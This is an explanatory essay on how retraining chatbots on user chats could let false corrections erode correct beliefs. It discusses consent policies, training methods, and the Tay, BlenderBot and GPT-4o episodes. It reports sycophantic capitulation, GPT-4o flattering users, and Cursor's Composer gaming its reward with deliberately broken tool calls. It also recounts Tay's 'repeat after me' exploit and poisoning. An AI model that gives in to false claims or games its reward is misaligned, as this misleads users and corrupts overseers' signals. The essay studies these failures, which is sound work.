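# Retraining on user conversations: can users' false corrections erode what a model correctly believes?

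## How do users' statements get into a model's training data?

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records of how people use them, and they train later versions of their models on part of those records. The records, usually called deployment data, consist of prompts, answers, follow-up messages, ratings and edits. They contain many user assertions, which are factual claims people make while chatting, including corrections of the model. Many corrections are right and worth keeping, but some are wrong. If training treats both kinds alike, it could push a model from a correct answer to a false one. How likely this is depends first on what happens to a conversation after it ends.

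Suppose a user asks a chatbot which planet in the solar system is the hottest. The chatbot correctly answers Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat. The user objects that it must be Mercury, since that is the closest planet to the Sun. The chatbot apologises and agrees. The user clicks the thumbs-up button, and the company logs the exchange. The user's objection is called pushback, and the chatbot's abandoning a correct answer in response is called capitulation.

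### Three different outcomes

When a model gives in to a user who insists that Mercury is the hottest planet, its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change. The next person who asks will still get the correct answer, Venus. Some products have a memory feature that can carry the false claim into the same user's later chats, but it does this by adding notes to the model's input and doesn't affect other users.

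Retraining on the record, by contrast, changes the model's weights for everyone. One possible result is a more sycophantic model, which is readier to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is false. Such a model still answers Venus when another user asks without hinting at an answer, but it is quicker to agree if that user says Mercury. The other possible result is that the model answers Mercury even without a hint.

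A neutral question gives no hint of what the user believes, so neutral questions are used to test what a model believes. Here, "belief" means what the model answers to neutral questions, together with what its answer probabilities and internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) show it treats as true. Belief erosion is a fall, after retraining, in the model's tendency to hold a correct answer on neutral questions. Erosion can be partial. If a model used to say Venus 95 times in 100 and now says it 80 times, its belief has eroded even though Venus is still its most common answer. A tester who only asks "I think it's Mercury, am I right?" cannot tell erosion from sycophancy, since both produce a yes.

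### Collection and consent

The Venus chat can be used for training only if the user's privacy settings allow it. Barrett (2026) reported for Scripps News, in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect chats to improve their answers.

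OpenAI may train on a user's ChatGPT conversations until the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic adopted the practice later. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it asked existing users to decide by October 8, 2025 whether their chats could train its models, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Anthropic presents this as a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables the setting.

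Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* permits the company to train generative models on saved chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. In a May 2025 FAQ, xAI (2025) offered Grok users a way to opt out of training, except for some people outside the EU and UK who used Grok without logging in. xAI reissued its terms and privacy policy in October 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, so the FAQ may not describe current practice. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on EU users' questions to Meta AI and on adults' public posts.

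OpenAI and xAI both exclude business customers' chats from training by default, so the people whose false corrections could reach a model are mainly ordinary consumers.

The thumbs-up that approves "Mercury" in the example can also make the whole chat, including the false claim, available for training. At OpenAI, a rating can send the entire conversation to training even if the user has opted out. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with a feedback report from someone who has turned Keep Activity off. xAI's FAQ likewise reserved the right to train on feedback after an opt-out. Anthropic tells consumers in *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores a rated conversation for up to five years, unlinked from the user's ID, and may train on it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?* extends the rating clause to business products.

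### Filtering and review

The filters that companies describe deal mainly with privacy. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training sets. Anthropic promises in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* to remove or obscure sensitive data. A sentence about Mercury contains nothing sensitive, so it would pass these filters.

Google says human reviewers look at a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models. A reviewer who checks the astronomy in the Venus chat would mark the second answer as wrong and change it back to Venus. The corrected chat would then help teach the model to keep a correct answer when a user disputes it. A hurried reviewer who sees a polite apology and a satisfied user might leave the answer as Mercury. Google does not publish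 how often its reviewers check facts against a source. OpenAI's page on consumer data says it may send content to contractors for purposes including data annotation, but doesn't describe the annotators' task.

### How training methods use a chat

Before a conversation can become a training example, a person or program has to decide which words the model should imitate and which answer counts as better. The training method limits those decisions.

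Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The developer supplies a context and a target answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each successive word of the target more probable. Developers commonly use only the model's turns as targets and leave the user's turns as context. In the Venus chat, the target could be the model's apology and its switch to Mercury.

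Preference training uses judgements about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers based on human preferences. The chatbot then produces answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without a constraint, this process tends to find answers that score well but aren't good, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Developers therefore penalise the chatbot for diverging from a reference model, which is a fixed earlier version of the chatbot.

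Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. It needs pairs. For a context $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the reference model holds the new one back. Suppose the reference model gives Venus a probability of 0.90 and Mercury 0.05, and a careless pipeline has filed Mercury as the preferred answer. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the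 new model to 0.60 for Venus and 0.35 for Mercury, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss drops to 0.58, and by the standard of the formula the model has improved. No term in the formula stands for truth. The reference model slows the change, and it does so equally for true and false answers.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains a model on single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. A thumbs-up button produces this kind of data.

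The Venus chat contains five signals that these methods can use.

| Signal | In the example | Methods that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs-up on "Mercury" | KTO; a reward model; supervised fine-tuning on liked answers only |
| Objection | The complaint about "Venus" | A "bad" label in KTO; the rejected half of a DPO pair; a low reward in reinforcement learning |
| The claim itself | "Mercury is closest to the Sun, so it is hottest" | Fine-tuning that includes users' words as targets; methods that rewrite the first answer in light of the reply |
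| Changed answer | The apology and "Mercury" | A target in supervised fine-tuning; the preferred half of a DPO pair |
| Silence or departure | The closed window | A reward in reinforcement learning, if the developer reads silence as satisfaction |

The context attached to each signal matters most for belief erosion. The thumbs-up applies to an answer that followed an objection, so training on it mainly teaches the model to agree after objections, which is sycophancy. The objection applies to the answer "Venus", which followed a plain question. If training makes "Venus" less likely after that question, the belief can weaken without any effect having to spread from another context. On this reasoning, the objection threatens what the model believes more directly than the thumbs-up does, although only experiments can show how large either effect is.

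### A published recipe

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, describe in full one way to turn real chats into preference pairs. They used GPT-4o to sort users' messages by type in WildChat-1M, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Re-attempts with feedback, in which the user refines the request, clarifies it or criticises the answer, made up 26.51% of all messages, and praise made up 1.25%. After the fifth turn of a conversation, re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of users' messages. The category includes requests for more detail as well as factual corrections, but these figures show where the material for preference pairs lies. Most follow-up messages make a new request (40.40% of all messages), but users who react to an answer try for a better one far more often than they praise it.

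For each such message, the model rewrites its earlier answer in light of the feedback. DPO then trains on the pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. In the Venus chat, the rewrite would say Mercury, and the model would be trained to prefer it to Venus when given only the user's question. This format is the most likely to erode a belief. A related technique, self-distillation, doesn't use pairs. It trains the model to answer without seeing the user's reply as it would answer after seeing it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies this technique to the same kind of chats.

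Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, and they also apply a general quality filter. They report that quality filtering is essential with data this noisy. Whether filtering would catch the Mercury error depends on whether the reward model can identify the right answer and scores it above what the user seems to want. The second condition is doubtful, because the reward model is also given a persona, a summary of that user's preferences drawn from past chats, and favours answers that fit the persona.

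The method does help when users are right. In a test on mathematics problems, average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users were simulated, and they commented only on solutions that contained errors, pointing to the faulty step without ever giving an answer of their own. The training data included no confident users with false answers, which is the case that matters for the Venus chat.

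### Release, and the next round

After training, the developer tests and releases the new version, and users' reactions to it supply the next batch of data. Chatbot makers rarely reveal how quickly this cycle repeats, but Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is an exception. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains Tab on which suggestions programmers accept or reject.

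Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version and converts them into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version several times a day. In a comparison on live users, code written by the retrained model stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

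A drop in dissatisfied follow-ups normally means that the model is doing better work, but it can also mean that the model has learned to avoid complaints. Composer learned to avoid them in two ways. The pipeline at first threw out examples with broken tool calls (malformed requests to read a file or run a command), so the model learned to make a broken call whenever it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. A chatbot could avoid complaints just as easily by agreeing with mistaken users.

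Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done, and that a reward that accurately captures what users want will lead to a better model. This is a fair argument for code, since users can see when a program does not run. It applies poorly to the question of which planet is hottest. The user who wrongly believed it was Mercury left content when the model agreed, and nothing in the user's later behaviour would reveal the mistake. The tests before release offer some protection, but they would detect a lost belief only if they included a question about it.

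### What companies do not disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all tell users that they may train models on chats, but they do not explain how a chat becomes a training example. Their public terms do not specify whether a thumbs-up counts for one answer or the whole conversation, whether an objection turns the earlier answer into a rejected one, or whether anyone checks the user's claim before the model learns from it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* names users as one of several sources of training information and lists the stages of training, but does not specify which sources are used at which stage. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it confirmed that it had used ratings as a training signal. Google's account of its reviewers is the most informative of the companies' current public documents. Meta researchers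 helped develop Jin and colleagues' training method, but the work used public data and a small open model, so it is not evidence of what Meta does with Meta AI chats.

Outside assessments find that developers disclose little about the data they train on. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on transparency, and the average fell to about 41 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. Training data and usage data were among the least disclosed topics. One item in the index covers whether a developer discloses the main sources of usage data used to build a model. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI zero on that item and zero on disclosing how it processes data. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but after the requirement took effect, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers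 Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

It is uncertain how much companies train their models on chats, because terms of use give them permission to do so but don't show how much they use it. Kleine Buening and colleagues at ETH Zurich and MIT write that the information in user interactions is "typically discarded", while Cursor retrains on it several times a day. None of the large chatbot makers has published how much it trains on chats.

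## What happened when deployed systems learned from their users?

Three chatbot releases have better public documentation than most: Microsoft's Tay (2016), Meta's BlenderBot 3 (2022) with its retrained successor, and an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o (2025). All three behaved badly in public, but bad output alone doesn't show that a system learned from its users. A chatbot may repeat a slur because someone typed it a moment earlier, or because similar text was in its original training data. So in each case it matters what the system learned from and whether its weights changed.

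### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a flippant 19-year-old, on March 23, 2016. People could talk to it on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft built Tay mainly from anonymised public data, according to the project's web page, as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. Staff cleaned and filtered that data, and a team that included improvisational comedians wrote further material. According to a copy of the landing page's text on Product Hunt, visitors were also told that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it, and that Microsoft might keep their conversations for up to a year to improve the service.

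Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. By then it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Many of the tweets were racist or misogynistic, and some denied the Holocaust.

Much of Tay's offensive output came from users telling it what to say. Tay would repeat any words that followed the phrase "repeat after me", and *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) describes how people from anonymous message boards soon used this to make it post the most offensive things they could think of. *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016) reports that a search of Tay's tweets found many of the worst were copies of what users had written. Copying on command involves no learning, since the words come from the message Tay has just received.

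Other offensive tweets were not copies. In an otherwise unremarkable chat, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Both exchanges look like belief erosion, because neither question hinted at the false answer. But there is no record of anyone asking Tay the same questions before the abuse began, so its answers may have been just as bad at launch. The false claims could have come from public data that the filters missed, or from phrases Tay had picked up from other users that day.

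Tay's answers were also unstable. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cancer" and said it now loved feminism, and The Verge concluded that it had no coherent ideology. If a system's answer changes from one chat to the next, it is hard to say that it ever held a correct belief that users could erode.

Even if Tay picked up phrases from users, its weights may not have changed. A chatbot can choose its replies from a stored collection of sentences, and adding users' sentences to that collection changes what it tells other people without any retraining. Microsoft has not disclosed whether Tay worked this way or updated its weights while live. Nor has it explained whether its engineers built the "repeat after me" command or Tay acquired it from data. A Microsoft spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products", which may mean the company planned to do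 some of the learning later. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* noted at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from hateful users.

Later accounts of Tay go further than the evidence supports. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Tay as a case of poisoning, which means deliberately placing examples in training data to change a system's behaviour. According to its entry, as reproduced on PromptRiskDB, attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then produced the same kind of language in chats with innocent users. Tay's unprompted remarks are well documented. The copied tweets plausibly caused them, but this is an inference, because Microsoft has never published the data or logs that could confirm it.

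Microsoft changed its explanation within two days. On March 24, it first attributed some of Tay's inappropriate responses to learning from the kinds of interactions people were having with it. It then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", in a statement quoted in DW's *A racist machine*. On March 25, it apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and attributed the tweets to a coordinated attack by a subset of people who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, which it did not identify.

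Microsoft deleted many of the tweets, blocked some of the users who had provoked them, and promised adjustments that it never described. Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had launched with some filters for vulgarity (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*). Tay came back online by accident on March 30, got stuck in a loop of repeated tweets, and went offline again. Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo, that December but never relaunched Tay, so there is no repaired version to compare with the original.

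### BlenderBot 3 before retraining

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on August 5, 2022, as a research demonstration. The chatbot ran on a language model with 175 billion weights, and it could search the internet and keep notes about the user. Users could rate each message, and those who clicked thumbs-down could pick a reason from a menu that included "Nonsensical / Incorrect".

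Unlike Microsoft, Meta explained how its chatbot would learn from users. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) state in *BlenderBot 3* that the model does not update while people use it. Meta would collect conversations from users who agreed to share them, then retrain the model on them in large batches.

Within days, the chatbot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president, Hearing (2022) reported for Fortune in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*. Meta had not yet retrained it on any of these conversations, so users' messages could not have changed its weights. The remarks must have come from another source, such as the original training data, web pages it found, or the chat itself. Without Meta's statement about batches, an outsider could easily have concluded that the chatbot had learned the remarks from its users, as Tay had.

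Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the chatbot's release in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). By August 8, Meta had collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's responses as inappropriate and 1.36% as nonsensical.

### BlenderBot 3x, retrained on the public's conversations

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta retrained the chatbot on the public's conversations and feedback to produce BlenderBot 3x. Meta also released the data, which contains over 353,000 conversations, about 6.2 million messages and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. The experiments used a fixed subset of 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months.

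Xu and colleagues put the hostile share at about 30%, but the figure depends heavily on the cut-off. They ran a safety classifier, a program that detects offensive text, over every conversation. If a conversation counts as hostile when the classifier flags more than 5% of its messages, 26% of conversations were hostile. The share rises to 42% with a cut-off of 2% and to 47% with a cut-off of 1%. These figures measure only offensiveness, so a polite user who repeatedly insisted that Mercury is the hottest planet would have counted as an ordinary user.

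To test how reliable the feedback was, the researchers paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages, with three people voting on each. The crowdworkers approved 89.7% of the chatbot's messages that users had liked and 82.5% of those that had drawn no reaction, so likes were only mildly informative. Objections were less reliable, as crowdworkers approved 53.2% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical and 38.4% of those flagged as off-topic. A developer who treated every thumbs-down as proof of a bad answer would have trained the model to avoid thousands of reasonable ones.

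The crowdworkers' votes don't measure truth either. The workers judged whether a reply was good or bad in its conversation, and their options for a bad reply included "off topic", "repeating" and "ignoring the last turn". The task did not require them to look anything up. The users' menu combined nonsense with factual error, so the published counts don't show how often users disputed a fact, or how often they were right.

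Xu and colleagues then trained a reward model to label messages as good or bad. When it was trained on about 94,000 of the users' own ratings, its labels matched the crowdworkers' on 80.7% of test messages. Removing ratings from users who looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker ratings instead gave 88.8%. Crowdworkers had also labelled the test messages, which gives their ratings some advantage, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a small set of careful ratings was more useful than a large set of casual ones.

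The researchers used the reward model's labels to decide how to train on each of the chatbot's past replies. They trained the model to imitate the good replies. For bad replies, they used a method called Cringe loss, which goes through the reply word by word, picks another word that the model considered likely at that point, and makes it more probable relative to the bad one. They first compared several ways of using the data on a smaller model with 3 billion weights.

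| Deployment data added to training | Replies that the reward model scored as good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| All of the users' messages, as text to imitate | 79.0% |
| All of the chatbot's messages, as text to imitate | 84.2% |
| The chatbot's messages, with users' own ratings | 85.1% |
| The chatbot's messages, with labels from a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% |
| The chatbot's messages, with labels from the main reward model | 90.4% |
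| The same, with a second round on newly generated replies | 94.5% |

Training the model to imitate users made it worse. Imitation is the training format most likely to copy a user's false claim into the weights, but the lower score does not show that this happened, because users' messages were often rude or irrelevant. The test also scored only how well the model played the chatbot's side of the conversation.

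Using the ratings directly helped a little, and filtering them through a reward model helped much more. The size of the improvement is hard to judge from this table because the main reward model both labelled the training data and scored the results. On a second measure, word overlap with replies written by experts in the lab, the same two-round method raised the score only from 16.5 to 17.8, while training directly on users' ratings lowered it to 15.2.

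The researchers therefore used human judges to evaluate the full-sized model. They ran three rounds of training, kept only examples that the reward model labelled with more than 80% confidence, and threw out approved replies from conversations with users who had posted unsafe messages. In a test of 213 conversations, all with contexts that the researchers considered safe, crowdworkers approved 85.3% of replies from the original BlenderBot 3, then 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds of training. On the public site, across 957 conversations, users liked 3.47% of the new model's messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

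These results are good evidence that a developer can learn from a partly hostile public and end up with a chatbot that people prefer. They also show that repeated training doesn't have to make a model worse, at least over three rounds with paid judges correcting the labels.

Training the smaller model on the reward model's labels raised its average score from 83.3% to 90.4%, but in the most hostile conversations the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers suspected that some of the replies labelled as good were in fact unsafe. They fixed the problem by training the model to change the subject in unsafe contexts and penalising it for doing so in safe ones, which brought the share of safe replies to 99.6%. They could fix it because they had a separate test for safety. The average could also rise while factual accuracy fell, and they had no separate test for that.

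The closest measure of false statements was the "nonsensical" category, where the evidence conflicts. Crowdworkers put 2.5% of the final model's replies in this category, down from 4.6%, while users of the public site flagged slightly more, 0.52% compared with 0.38%. Both changes rest on small numbers, and neither measure separates false statements from garbled ones. Meta AI also reported that BlenderBot 3 was factually incorrect 47% less often than BlenderBot 2, but it made that comparison before training on any public conversations.

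### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's project was research on a chatbot with a modest audience. OpenAI applied user ratings to the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem OpenAI published a week after the release, explains what went wrong.

The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Unlike BlenderBot 3's early problems, this behaviour followed a change to the model's weights. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

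OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. A simple calculation shows how a new signal can have this effect without anyone touching the old one. Suppose that training rewards a weighted sum of two scores,

$$R(y) = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}(y) + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}(y)$$

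where $y$ is an answer and $w$ is the weight on the ratings. OpenAI has not published its weights or scores, so the numbers here are invented. A user insists that Mercury is the hottest planet. The main signal gives 0.9 to an answer that stands by Venus and 0.3 to one that gives in. The ratings signal, which reflects how pleased the user is likely to be, gives 0.2 and 0.9. With $w$ at 0.3, standing by Venus earns 0.69 and giving in earns 0.48, so training still favours the truth. With $w$ at 0.5 the totals are 0.55 and 0.60, and training now favours Mercury.

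The main signal will not always separate the two answers so clearly. If a user wants approval for a rash decision, that signal might score a frank answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4. With the same ratings scores, the flattering answer then wins by 0.55 to 0.48 when ratings have a weight of only 0.3. Sycophancy should therefore appear first in personal advice, where quality is hard to score, and later in questions with a checkable answer. That fits the behaviour OpenAI described, which was mostly about feelings and decisions, so the episode is weaker evidence about facts than it may seem.

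It is unclear how much of the change was due to the ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed once they were combined. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Separating the causes would require comparing the released model with one trained without the ratings signal, and the post-mortem contains no such comparison.

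The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations that informed the launch decision tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of users on the old one, and the users with the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one partly measured user approval, which the new reward had trained the model to maximise, and a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would probably pass.

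Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had not specifically flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model because users in the test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company knew the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

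A rollback of this kind restores the old weights, so it undoes everything the model learned from the update, including any false beliefs. It does not remove users' conversations with the faulty version. For several days, ChatGPT users rated the answers of an unusually agreeable model, and OpenAI does not say whether it kept those ratings out of later training.

Most of the remedies OpenAI promised concern testing. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. Previously, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along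 with their known limitations. OpenAI did not promise in the post-mortem to stop rewarding models for thumbs-up ratings, which it still described as often useful.

### The missing test of factual answers

The three cases involved offensive output and excessive agreement. None of the makers published measurements of lasting change in factual answers to neutral questions, so the cases neither confirm nor rule out that correct beliefs eroded.

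The effect isn't difficult to measure. A developer would ask the model the same neutral questions, many times each, before and after retraining, and count the correct answers. It would also need a third model, retrained the same way but without the users' data, because any further training can change a model's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI had at least the before and after versions of GPT-4o, and it still had access to the sycophantic version after the rollback.

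Outsiders can't run that comparison, but they can run a similar one on BlenderBot. Meta released the weights of the smaller BlenderBot 3 models, and Xu and colleagues released the conversations and the code for Cringe loss. A researcher could select the chats in which users disputed a correct statement, retrain one model with those chats and another without them, and ask both about the disputed facts. BlenderBot 3 is weak by current standards, so the result might not carry over to newer models, but the false corrections would come from real users.

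## How often are users wrong when they correct a model, and when does the model give in?

No published study appears to have checked users' corrections against the facts in a large set of real chats, so the share that is false is unknown. Researchers have measured how often users object, how useful their objections are, and how models respond, and these results narrow the range of plausible answers.

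### Feedback in real chats

Users rarely rate a model's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users rated roughly 0.6% of turns in about 6,300 conversations with Cider Chat, a programming assistant. The ratings users do give can be mostly favourable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of users' ratings of Claude in October and November 2024 were thumbs-up, though people who rate answers may differ from those who don't.

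Written feedback is more common and mostly negative, partly because satisfied users often leave, as Jin and colleagues point out. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up message in 108 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in a conversation. When the feedback was negative, users rephrased the request, asked for something missing, said the answer was wrong, or said how to correct it. Usually only the last kind contains a user assertion, and many of these assertions express a wish, such as wanting the y-axis of a chart labelled, rather than a fact.

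Poor answers, rather than refusals, seem to trigger most complaints. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Praise was a doubtful guide to quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were thanking the model for complying with a request it should have refused.

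Users also miss errors. In an early test reported in *WikiChat* (2023), people commented favourably on conversations that contained plausible false statements. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a small fact-check of real conversations, in which nine of the 12 responses with factual claims contained at least one error. Two users preferred the answer with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, tested the model until it made something up, while another dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. A log would show only that both users disagreed with the model.

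People's preferences between two answers can be weak. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, an effect known as choice blindness. One person chose a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

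This suggests that many preference labels record a passing impression, though it doesn't mean that 91% of them are wrong, since ordinary labelling involves no such trick. Wu also found that standard checks can miss bad labels. Reversing 10% of the labels used to train a reward model lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When 50% were reversed, picking the response with the highest score was no better than picking one at random, yet the score of the chosen response kept rising as there were more responses to choose from.

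### How useful is the feedback for training?

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either with access to the complaint or from the user's original request alone. They then trained two small models to imitate the rewrites. The table shows the scores for one of them, Vicuna-7B, using data from WildChat.

| Training data | MT-Bench (80 short test questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
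|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Rewrites made with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints improved results on the easier benchmark but worsened them on the harder one. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. Mistral-7B, the other model, improved greatly on WildBench with either kind of rewrite because it was imitating a stronger model, but it improved less when the rewrites used the complaints.

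Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is more valuable than such results suggest, and that automated judges fail to show its value. They inserted errors into good answers, generated feedback about each error, and asked models to revise the answers. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a larger model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. The small model resolved 53% of complaints from real chats with feedback and 26% without it, and the larger model resolved 89% and 70%.

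They then asked an LLM judge to compare the two revisions. In the real chats where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If similar judges scored the earlier experiments, as they did for Liu and colleagues, they may have missed some real improvements.

The experiment is good evidence that accurate feedback helps, but it doesn't test false feedback. The feedback on the artificial errors was accurate by design. For the real complaints, an automated check measured whether the revision did what the user wanted, not whether the user was right. If a user had wrongly objected to "Venus", a revision that said "Mercury" could have counted as a success, and a judge who preferred "Venus" would have counted as mistaken. The check also agreed poorly with human annotators on real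 complaints, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the artificial errors.

Before the test on real chats, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove feedback that applied only to one person, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Training on all the feedback would therefore teach many individual preferences as general rules, even where no user had made a factual mistake.

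### Why objections become weaker evidence as models improve

The chance that an objection is mistaken depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the user. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $d$ the share of wrong answers that users dispute, and $f$ the share of right answers that they dispute. The share of disputes that target right answers is then

$$\frac{af}{af+(1-a)d}$$

Suppose users dispute 40% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones, both invented rates. A model with 80% accuracy gives 200 wrong answers in every 1,000, and users dispute 80 of them. They also dispute 24 of the 800 right answers, so 24 of the 104 disputes are mistaken.

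| Model accuracy | Disputes of wrong answers, per 1,000 answers | Disputes of right answers, per 1,000 answers | Share of disputes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 23% |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | 88% |

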